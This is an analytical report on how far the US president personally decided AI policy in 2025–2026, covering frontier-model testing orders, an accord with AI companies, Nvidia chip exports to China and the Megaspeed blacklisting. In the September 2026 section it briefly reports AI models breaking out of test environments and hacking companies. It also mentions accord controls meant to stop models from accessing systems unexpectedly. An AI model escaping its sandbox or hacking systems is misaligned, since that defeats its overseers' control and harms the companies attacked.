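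Trump took step 3 for the appointments when he chose who would work on the policy. Kupor says Trump also told them not to create bottlenecks for innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward. Almost any policy could arguably fit that instruction, from company audits to a strict licence that officials process quickly. The Force will make recommendations to Trump, so he may return to step 3 in February, but what he can choose then will depend largely on the options Clayton's group gives him.

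The president had no visible part in some of the work that followed. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. It absorbed the task force that Bondi had set up in January, and it can ask other parts of the department to notify it before they bring charges in cases involving AI. Bracewell notes that its impact remains to be seen. Trump was probably at step 0 or 1 on how the task force would operate.

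Officials also worked out details of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
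| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are more specific than the accord's headings, but they leave mostly undefined how good the controls must be. Each company can apparently write its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor. Trump does not appear in the report of the meeting, which suggests that the milestones belong at step 0 or 1.

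### What the agencies kept

By October the voluntary reviews were running. Unnamed sources told Curi that the Commerce Department was managing them and that they had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The office running them was probably CAISI, though Curi does not name it.

Commerce's role is surprising because the June order assigned the benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and gave Commerce only an advisory role. Its role is compatible with the order if the NSA decides which models qualify and Commerce runs the reviews. Commerce may also have been chosen for convenience, since CAISI already had staff and agreements with the companies. Either way, officials seem to have worked out the practical division of labour themselves.

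The signed order did settle one large technical question by using only cyber capabilities to decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model's biological abilities as well as its hacking. CAISI can still run such tests by agreement with a company, but the order doesn't call for them.

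The officials who drafted the order probably made that choice. They were concerned about Mythos and the banks, and the May draft already focused on cyber capabilities. Trump accepted that focus when he signed the order in June. Nothing in the accounts of the calls suggests that Sacks or anyone else discussed biological risks with him.

### How far the president set direction

On one reading of these three years, the president sets direction, timing and names, while agencies keep the technical work. The table shows a grade for each of the main decisions.

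| Decision | President's part | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules in the 2023 order | Biden signed | 2 | The text |
| Revocation, January 2025 | Trump reversed a policy, as promised | 4 | Public statements |
| Change to CAISI, June 2025 | None known | 0–1 | Announcement by Lutnick |
| Order against state laws | Trump had called for one federal standard | 3–4, provisional | Public statements |
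| Cancelled signing, May 2026 | Trump rejected the text | 4 | His own words, and unnamed sources on his reasons |
| Cut to 30 days, June 2026 | Trump's refusal led to it | 2–4, provisional | Unnamed sources |
| Self-regulatory body | Trump heard objections | 1–4, provisional | Unnamed sources |
| September accord | Trump signed | At least 2 | Public signing |
| Term "super intelligence" | Trump signed, and perhaps chose it | 2–4, probably 4 | Circumstantial |
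| Leaders of the Force | Trump appointed them | 3 | His announcement |
| Cyber benchmark and model reviews | None known | 0–1 | The order's text, and unnamed sources |
| Milestones of 3 December | None reported | 0–1 | White House statement |

The table supports the second half of the reading fairly well. No account describes a president choosing a test, a threshold or a model to examine. The June order allows a comparison within one document, because the same president handled all of it in the same weeks. The length of the review, a single number that anyone can argue about, changed after he objected, while the job of setting the cyber threshold, which requires specialists, went to the NSA.

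This comparison is flawed because the two questions also differed in how much attention they got. Reporters wrote about the 90-day figure but hardly at all about the benchmark, which is classified. Because of that secrecy, outsiders probably wouldn't find out if Trump had asked about the benchmark. The evidence fits the claim that complexity keeps matters with agencies, but it can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of low media attention or secrecy.

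"Direction" is a less accurate description of Trump's part. He clearly set it in January 2025, and probably in the order against state laws. But the move back towards testing in 2026 started with Mythos and with officials such as Bessent, and Trump resisted it before accepting most of it. In May, and perhaps again over the self-regulatory body, he acted more like someone with a veto. A president's own views are the best guide to the next policy if he sets the direction, but if he mostly blocks what he dislikes, predicting it also requires knowing what officials will propose to him and who will call him afterwards.

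Timing is also harder to separate from technical work than the reading implies, because a shorter review limits what testers can do. If a thorough test takes six weeks, a 90-day review leaves time to repeat it after the developer fixes a problem, while 30 days is too short to finish it once. The president would then have weakened the tests without saying anything about their content. How long the classified tests take is not public, so it is unclear whether 30 days is enough.

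Agencies also keep the technical work only as long as companies cooperate. A developer can decline the review, and under the accord the companies' own teams and auditors are responsible for much of the monitoring. The 2026 policy leaves more of the technical judgement outside the government than Biden's order did, because that order required developers to report.

Congress may soon take some of these choices away from the president and the agencies. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. It would also override state laws only where they are less strict, which differs greatly from what Trump ordered in December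 2025. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December. If the bill passes, Trump could sign or veto it, but he could not rewrite it on his own as he can an executive order.

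## Who decided United States exports of AI chips, 2025–2026

Exporting AI chips is as technical as testing AI models, but Trump made far more of the decisions about it himself. He decided which Nvidia chips China could buy and bargained over the government's share of the revenue. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run frontier AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, often speaks to Trump directly.

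### How chip licensing normally works

Since 2022, companies have needed a government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system, which has five main parts.

1. **Threshold.** BIS sets the level of performance above which a chip needs a licence.
2. **Application.** The seller applies to BIS and names the buyer and the intended use.
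3. **Review.** The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments consider the application. If they disagree, they can appeal to higher committees and finally to the president.
4. **Conditions.** Officials attach terms to the licence, such as checks on who will use the chips. They often discuss these terms with the seller.
5. **Enforcement.** BIS agents look for chips that have reached the wrong users. The government can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, after which sellers need a licence to supply it.

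Several departments share the decision to blacklist a company. Commerce leads a committee that includes State, Defense and Energy, and it consults the Treasury when appropriate (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*).

Since 2023, the main threshold has been based on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit for China is 4,800, with lower limits for some chips that have high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for the Chinese market, and it scores about 2,400.

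Few presidents could judge whether 4,800 is the right limit. If the process works as designed, the president is at step 0 or 1 on the scale of involvement for most licences, and at step 3 when departments bring him a dispute. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, disliked this arrangement. "The bureaucracies want to control these decisions," he said in 2025, according to The Daily Wire.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

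The Biden administration allowed H20 sales, but Trump's policy on the chip changed at least twice in 2025. A senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites an NPR report from early April that his administration had dropped a planned restriction after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club. Any effect of the dinner was brief, because the government tightened its rules that spring and H20 sales to China stopped in April. Trump later assured Nvidia that it could ship the chips, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

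Nvidia announced in July that it would get the licences, after Huang met Trump. Axios (2025) reported that the White House did not confirm this at the time. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Semafor he wasn't sure but thought "some CEOs talked the president into it".

Trade talks with China may also explain the reversal. *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) relays a Financial Times report that the administration had told BIS to hold back on tougher controls to protect the talks and secure a meeting with Xi Jinping. China had just restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, which American manufacturers need. Huang's lobbying and the trade talks both favoured allowing H20 sales, so we can't tell from the reversal which mattered more.

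Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chip so that Chinese developers would keep depending on American technology, Quartz reported. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the new approach as a "sliding scale". Letting China buy the fourth-best chip raises the limit with each new generation of American chips, whereas a fixed limit of 4,800 holds China at the same level as those chips improve. The new rule also replaces a calculation with a ranking, which a president can decide on much more easily.

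Officials were slow to act on the reversal. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* reports that thousands of export applications had stalled at BIS, and that sources told Reuters it had issued no H20 licences. The bureau had lost staff and was nearly paralysed, so the delay may have reflected a lack of capacity more than resistance to Trump.

In August the administration agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down, which places Trump at step 4. The Wire China reported that Nvidia's competitor AMD got the same terms for a similar chip.

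Trump's decision to allow H20 sales to China had little practical effect because the sales also depended on Beijing. Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia sold none there between April and early November, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*.

### Why Trump did not raise Blackwell with Xi

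In August 2025, Trump said he might let China have a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with 30 to 50 per cent less capability. Nvidia says that servers using its B200, a Blackwell chip, are about three times as powerful as H100 servers for training AI models. If the reduction applied evenly, a B200 cut by 30 per cent would still be about 2.1 times as powerful as an H100, and one cut by 50 per cent about 1.5 times. The H100 already scores more than three times the limit for China. A president needs technical advice to know what such a reduction would allow, even though he can propose it without any.

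Trump was due to meet Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Officials told the Journal that he wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, told him that the sales would strengthen China's data centres and threaten national security. Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also objected. Faced with nearly unanimous opposition, Trump did not raise the subject at the meeting.

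The question of Blackwell exports reached the president partly because of a summit, unlike any of the earlier cases, from the hydrogen bomb to derivatives. The United States was already preparing other concessions in exchange for magnets, and Trump could also offer chips.

Trump was at step 3, because he chose not to raise the matter. But he had been inclined to discuss it, so his advisers changed the result. The officials who described this to the Journal may have exaggerated their own success, though Trump's public remarks changed in the same direction. After the trip, he said of Blackwell that "we don't give that chip to other people".

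### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

Within about six weeks of the Busan meeting, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is older than Blackwell chips but far more powerful than the H20. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, about 15,800, and more memory. This decision departed much further from the existing threshold than the H20 reversal did.

Lutnick had said in November that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Because he said this on the record before the approval, it is better evidence than a later claim of credit, and it supports a grade of at least step 3. Prosecutors were apparently still enforcing the old policy on the day Trump changed it. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee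 (2025), senators complained that his decision came hours after the Justice Department had announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips.

The evidence for step 4 comes from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. After hearing closed-door testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in December 2026, Meeks said Trump had "personally negotiated with Jensen Huang" over the government's share (Asianet Newsable, *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal*). Meeks opposes Trump and was summarizing Teter's testimony, but his account is plausible because Trump had described similar bargaining over the H20.

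Lawyers then had to find a legal form for the payment. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Teter had warned that Nvidia could not simply hand over profits, according to Meeks's statement in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The administration decided to bring the chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, into the United States before sending them to China, so that it could collect the 25 per cent as a tariff on imports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. This route also let officials screen the chips. If Meeks is right, Trump set the price, and lawyers and officials worked out how to collect it.

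### Writing the licence conditions

The administration formally approved H200 sales in January 2026, with conditions. Officials wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to check buyers who ordered more than a few thousand. A cloud company could otherwise rent computing power over the internet to users whom the seller would not be allowed to supply.

Teter discussed the terms with more than a dozen officials that month. He told them he had met with Trump and Huang and said, "He wants this to go fast," according to a Semafor report of 13 November 2026 that Freedom Bunker summarizes. He called the rule on cloud customers a deal-killer. Nvidia also wanted vetting to apply only to purchases of at least tens of thousands of chips, which would have exempted purchases worth billions of dollars. In another exchange, Teter accused officials of misrepresenting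 Trump's policies and scolded them for not carrying out the president's agenda.

If this account is accurate, officials heard the president's wishes from a lawyer for the company they were regulating, and they could not easily check what Trump had said or whether "fast" meant weaker conditions. The account doesn't show that Trump chose any condition. At most, he expressed a wish about timing, which counts as step 1 for the conditions. Such a wish can still influence what officials write.

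Chinese companies also had some input. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others to comment on the draft conditions, and Teter passed on their views in a call with American agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, had asked Teter to join the call, according to the House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is not clear whether Commerce accepted any of the companies' suggestions.

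Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the result was "lengthy and robust". BIS said that all four reviewing departments had to approve the final version. Both statements are consistent with the normal process, in which officials need companies' knowledge of their own products, but that need also gives companies influence. Former congressional staff members told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that it could not build reliable location tracking for its chips. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built tracking software. One former staff member accused Nvidia of lying, though a company can honestly call something impractical and later manage to do it.

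Sales were slow. In April, Lutnick said Chinese companies had still bought no H200s because Beijing would not let them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Sources also described disagreements over terms on the American side. But the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House committee. Some H200s have since reached China, but Teter told the committee he knew of no checks by Nvidia on their location after delivery. Conditions that looked good on paper may therefore have done little to control who used the chips.

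### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, runs data centres in Southeast Asia and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections involving Nvidia, BIS and a Malaysian ministry had found no illicit transfers, but IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* notes that none of the three had publicly confirmed this.

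Officials were considering adding Megaspeed to the Entity List as early as spring 2025, a former State Department official told Semafor. In June 2025, BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg. Teter testified that he might not have told Nvidia's customers in the region about the ban, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have made the ban public and legally binding.

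The president reportedly gave approval three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November, for action against companies suspected of diverting chips. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported this in *Scoop*, citing six high-level sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. In May, Trump and other officials had received a classified memo about security concerns involving Huang and a Megaspeed executive. The sources said Lutnick and Kessler then resisted pressure to act. At meetings of deputies, Kessler said the decision belonged to Lutnick.

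On 5 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was still not on the list. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sided with Bessent. Lutnick appeared to agree, then said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who backed the controls. Trump then said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. The others told him Trump had already decided.

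Commerce denied that the exchange between Bessent and Lutnick took place and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Powell reports in *White House Officials Clash as Nvidia Affair Raises National Security Questions* that a spokesperson later said the two departments had a strong working relationship and were committed to Trump's agenda. The two Axios reports also differ on Lutnick's answer in the Situation Room. Curi and Caputo report that he said he would look into the matter, and they don't mention the Oval Office meeting. He may have given both answers. The sources seem to have favoured tighter controls, so they had reason to blame him for the delay.

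Trump may also have changed his mind after the earlier approvals. One official told Axios that Lutnick had once met the president privately to talk him out of the limits. The Journal reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, that Trump took no action when his advisers circulated the memo in spring. That is hard to reconcile with a firm decision in May. Trump went to China in May and gave a state dinner for Xi in September, so listing Megaspeed in May or August could have harmed preparations for a meeting. Lutnick may have disobeyed a clear order, or he may have relied on a more recent conversation that the others did not know about. Step 3 is a reasonable grade for 5 November, but the two earlier approvals are more doubtful.

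Officials on both sides claimed to know what Trump wanted. According to Burris's *Trump Cabinet brawl*, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump had approved the H200, a better chip. Bessent may have misspoken or been describing the policy he preferred. In January, Teter had cited Trump's wishes in an effort to speed up sales.

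Commerce finally added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, along with six companies that officials linked to it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. One of the companies was a unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, ending the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

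In the eighteen days since Trump's third approval, the press had reported the security concerns about Megaspeed, and Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force Commerce to decide within thirty days. Bessent had also said publicly that other departments had wanted the listing "for months" but that "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Trump's approvals in May and August, when few people outside the government knew of the case, had not led to a listing. Media attention may therefore affect whether officials carry out a president's decision as well as whether he makes one. A single case can't establish this, particularly since the meetings with Xi were also over by November.

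Research on failed orders usually focuses on career officials, courts or weak agencies. In this case, the reported obstacle was a cabinet secretary whom Trump had appointed and could have dismissed. A president who takes a decision away from an agency may still need the agency's head to sign the documents.

Trump got a much quicker result on another question that month. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on the day Commerce listed Megaspeed. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had spent the weekend assuring board members that the government did not consider Huang a security risk. Lutnick, Rubio and the CIA director were not involved. Trump said he had "convinced" the board, although its members had already signalled privately that they were serious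 about bringing Huang back. He could give most of the assurances by telephone, without waiting for an agency to publish anything.

### Huang's influence and the officials' part

Trump's relationship with Huang could explain much of this record. According to the Journal's sources, Trump often called Huang at night to consult him on major decisions and frequently overruled officials who raised concerns about Huang. Huang also reportedly urged Trump to act against state AI laws. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official under Biden, told the Journal that the episode showed "the dangers of personalizing policy decisions". The White House declined to comment on the relationship.

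Critics also point to financial links between Nvidia and Trump. According to The New Republic, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom before the H200 approval. Trump's brokerage accounts have bought millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares since 2025, though the White House says that independent managers handle them. The order of events doesn't show that the gift or the shares affected a decision.

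On the other hand, advisers and officials often determined what came of Trump's decisions, and so did the Chinese government.

| Matter | Trump's part | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, 2025 | Reversed the ban and bargained over the share | 4 | No sales by November, after Beijing discouraged them |
| Blackwell, October 2025 | Dropped the subject after advisers objected | 3 | China did not get the chips |
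| H200 sales, December 2025 | Approved them and reportedly negotiated the charge | 3–4 | None sold by April 2026, some later |
| H200 licence conditions | Reportedly wanted speed | 0–1, provisional | Four departments approved the terms |
| Megaspeed, 2026 | Reportedly approved action three times | 3, provisional | Listed about six months after the first approval |

Huang's access to Trump did not give him control over export decisions. He failed to win export approval for Blackwell, the product he was lobbying hardest for in October 2025, because almost all of Trump's senior advisers opposed it. Trump also took Musk's advice on Megaspeed, which Nvidia's critics would not expect from a president loyal to Huang.

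The H200 decision is the best evidence that Trump himself mattered. The limit of 4,800 did not allow the sale, and no court or law required him to change it. A president more attached to the existing controls could have refused, as Biden's administration had refused to let China buy chips of that class. It is harder to show that Huang was decisive, because Lutnick and Sacks had their own arguments for selling more and Trump wanted a trade deal with Xi. To separate these influences, historians will need to know what Trump's advisers recommended on the H200 and what he told Huang before he had heard them. Democrats in Congress have asked the White House to preserve its communications with Huang, but there may be no record of what was said in late-night telephone calls.

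## Why AI decisions rose to leaders: public attention, presidential style and other governments

Trump stopped an order on testing frontier AI models, bargained over the price of chip sales to China and picked the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, while specialists decided the cyber benchmark and most of the licence conditions. Four testable explanations could account for why some AI decisions reached Trump.

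| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public salience | Leaders take up a matter after public or media attention to it rises | Leaders act on matters that few people follow, or act before attention rises |
| Novelty and conflict between agencies | Matters rise when they are new or departments disagree, and sink once an agency has a routine for them | New and disputed matters stay with officials |
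| The president's habit of intervening | Trump intervenes in the same way outside AI, and other leaders with similar choices intervene less | He leaves comparable industries alone, or other leaders act as he does |
| Rivalry between states | Matters that affect a rival rise under any leader, especially around summits | Purely domestic AI matters rise just as often |

These explanations can all be partly true. A model that can break into banks' software might make headlines, cause disagreement between government departments and worry a rival government in the same week.

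### Worry and priority

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks, but hardly any bring it up themselves. In *Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Between March and September 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" never got more than 1 per cent of answers. In September, 30 per cent of people named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent inflation and 10 per cent immigration.

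Few voters choose AI as a top priority even when a survey lists it as an option. From 5 to 14 May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which issue Congress should make a top priority, and 1 per cent chose AI. The survey ended the week before Trump cancelled the signing.

Far more people say they are worried. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80 per cent of adults surveyed from 19 to 23 March 2026 said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Only 38 per cent were "very" concerned, so a headline figure depends heavily on which answers the pollster combines. In a Fox News poll of registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, 63 per cent were extremely or very worried, up seven points in two years. By October 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing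 too fast and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Neither kind of question measures attention well. Gallup's question can understate attention to an issue because each issue must compete with others, such as the price of food. As Wlezien pointed out, people also tend to name whatever is going badly. Asking about worry can overstate attention, because someone who never thinks about AI can still say it concerns her. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives a more direct measure. In June and July 2026, 76 per cent of adults said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI.

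AI therefore had the public's attention in 2026 but was a low priority for most voters. Priority probably matters more to politicians, since voters who care most about inflation are unlikely to change their vote over AI model testing. Senior congressional staff also seem to have thought AI was a low priority for voters. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey by Punchbowl News, found that 6 per cent of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93 per cent expected inflation and the cost of living to be among them.

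### Safety, jobs, power bills and data centres

"AI" covers several issues, and different parts of government deal with them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which had separate questions about each risk. The table combines the poll's results with Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's.

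| Concern | Share of adults | When asked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI will hack secure computer systems | 73% | October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that AI will eliminate many jobs | 65% | October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs available | 70%, up from 56% in April 2025 | March 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
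| Oppose new data centres in their area | 61%, up from 49% in February–March | June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68%, unchanged since February–March | June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Public concern about AI's effect on jobs has grown. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* cites Ipsos surveys in which support for government action against AI job losses rose from 43 per cent in April 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026. A second Fox News poll, from 14 to 17 November 2025, found that 58 per cent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30 per cent of workers were concerned that AI might make theirs obsolete. None of Trump's personal decisions on AI dealt mainly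 with jobs.

Data centres moved public opinion the most during 2026, partly because of electricity prices. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37 per cent of respondents would support a new data centre nearby. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reported that 41 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects.

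How much of the opposition comes from power bills is unclear, because survey results vary with how the question is asked. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three reasons, 72 per cent said electricity costs were one of theirs. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, researchers instead asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 13 per cent distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 per cent utility costs. People given a list may choose reasons they would not have thought of themselves, while people writing their own answers often stop after one. In either case, opposition to a data centre is poor evidence that someone wants the government to test frontier models.

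### Which came first

Public worry about AI was already high when Biden signed his order in October 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a YouGov survey from 18 to 21 July 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. An advocacy group that favours caution commissioned the survey, but the later polls support the same conclusion. Biden's order is compatible with the salience explanation, but because worry is high every year, it can't explain why a decision reached the president in a particular month.

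Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, the first from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Between them, Trump cancelled the May signing and then signed the June order. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change, and demand for regulation stayed the same. Trump's decisions that spring do not seem to have followed a rise in public concern or caused one.

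Chip exports fit the salience explanation even less well. Trump was more involved in them than in almost any other part of AI policy. Yet in Gallup's surveys from March to September 2026, no more than 1 per cent of respondents named China as the most important problem, and hardly anyone named foreign trade.

The events of September 2026 are the best evidence for salience as an explanation, if salience means media attention. According to Financial Express (2026), there were more and more reports of AI models breaking out of their test environments and hacking companies. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked governments to slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.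 They wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. On 19 September Trump said he would create an "AI Force", and within three weeks he had signed the accord with the companies and announced the Super Intelligence Force.

Trump took up AI after the coverage, as the salience explanation predicts, but he did not adopt the policy most people wanted. He called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the model of a leader who weighs the public's wishes against his own, the leader settles close to his own position only if he cares about the issue far more than he fears the voters. If he cares four times as much, policy ends up four-fifths of the way from the public's position to his.

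Presidents also create attention when they act. In *Learning About Presidential Power*, Goehring, Lowande and Shiraito (2025) used coverage of executive actions in 51 newspapers and Google search records to compare changes in searches about the president between periods with an executive action and similar periods without one. The most heavily covered actions raised these searches by about 20 per cent for up to a week, and nearly all of the effect came from the news coverage. A poll taken just after the accord or the new Force may therefore partly reflect Trump's own announcements. The study measured searches about presidents, not policies, so it doesn't show how much public interest in AI he created.

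### What the November 2026 vote showed

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, mainly because of prices. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters in most states from 22 October to 3 November, about four in ten said the economy was the country's most important issue and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Eighty-four per cent of registered voters had called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

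Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about six in ten voters in the AP poll said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. That is still a lot for a subject that 1 per cent name unprompted. However, voters could call several factors crucial, and about half called high prices crucial.

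The figures for data centres were similar. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called them crucial and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says they were a major factor for over half of voters. The three results are probably not independent, because both networks were clients of the AP Voter Poll. The 23 per cent for data centres and the "quarter" for AI may come from the same question, in which case they can't show how many voters cared about AI separately from data centres.

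Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the approved measures were in Ohio, and that some required approvals or changed zoning while others banned construction. Places where many people already opposed data centres were more likely to hold such a vote. The result is therefore good evidence of strong local opposition but little evidence of national opinion on AI regulation.

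Public attention moved decisions in this part of AI policy up to elected politicians and even to voters. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that electricity costs were already a key issue in the New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia elections of November 2025. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but after the backlash he announced that Texas would issue no new permits for data centres. He still lost the governorship. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits after his announcement, so even a governor's public decision took time to put into effect.

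Most people feel able to judge whether a large building should be allowed, as they do with Gormley's example of smoking in restaurants. The salience claim therefore works well for data centres, where governors, local governments and voters were the main decision makers, but poorly for chip exports and model tests, where the president decided.

Trump did not change his position in the days after the defeat. On 6 November he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). He can't be elected president again, which weakens one of the main reasons leaders respond to public attention.

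### New problems and divided departments

Novelty explains why AI policy reached the White House better than it explains why Trump decided it himself. Rudalevige's finding that presidents tend to centralize new and cross-departmental proposals fits the May draft, which dealt with a new danger and involved the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. White House staff did most of the work on that draft. Biden's 2023 order was at least as new and gave tasks to even more departments, but he seems only to have signed its testing rules.

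If novelty were the main reason leaders decided AI matters, those decisions should return to agencies once the agencies have a routine for them. This partly happened with model testing. By October 2026 Commerce was running the voluntary reviews, and there is no sign that Trump took part. But officials had been licensing chip sales to China since 2022 when Trump began to decide them himself in 2025.

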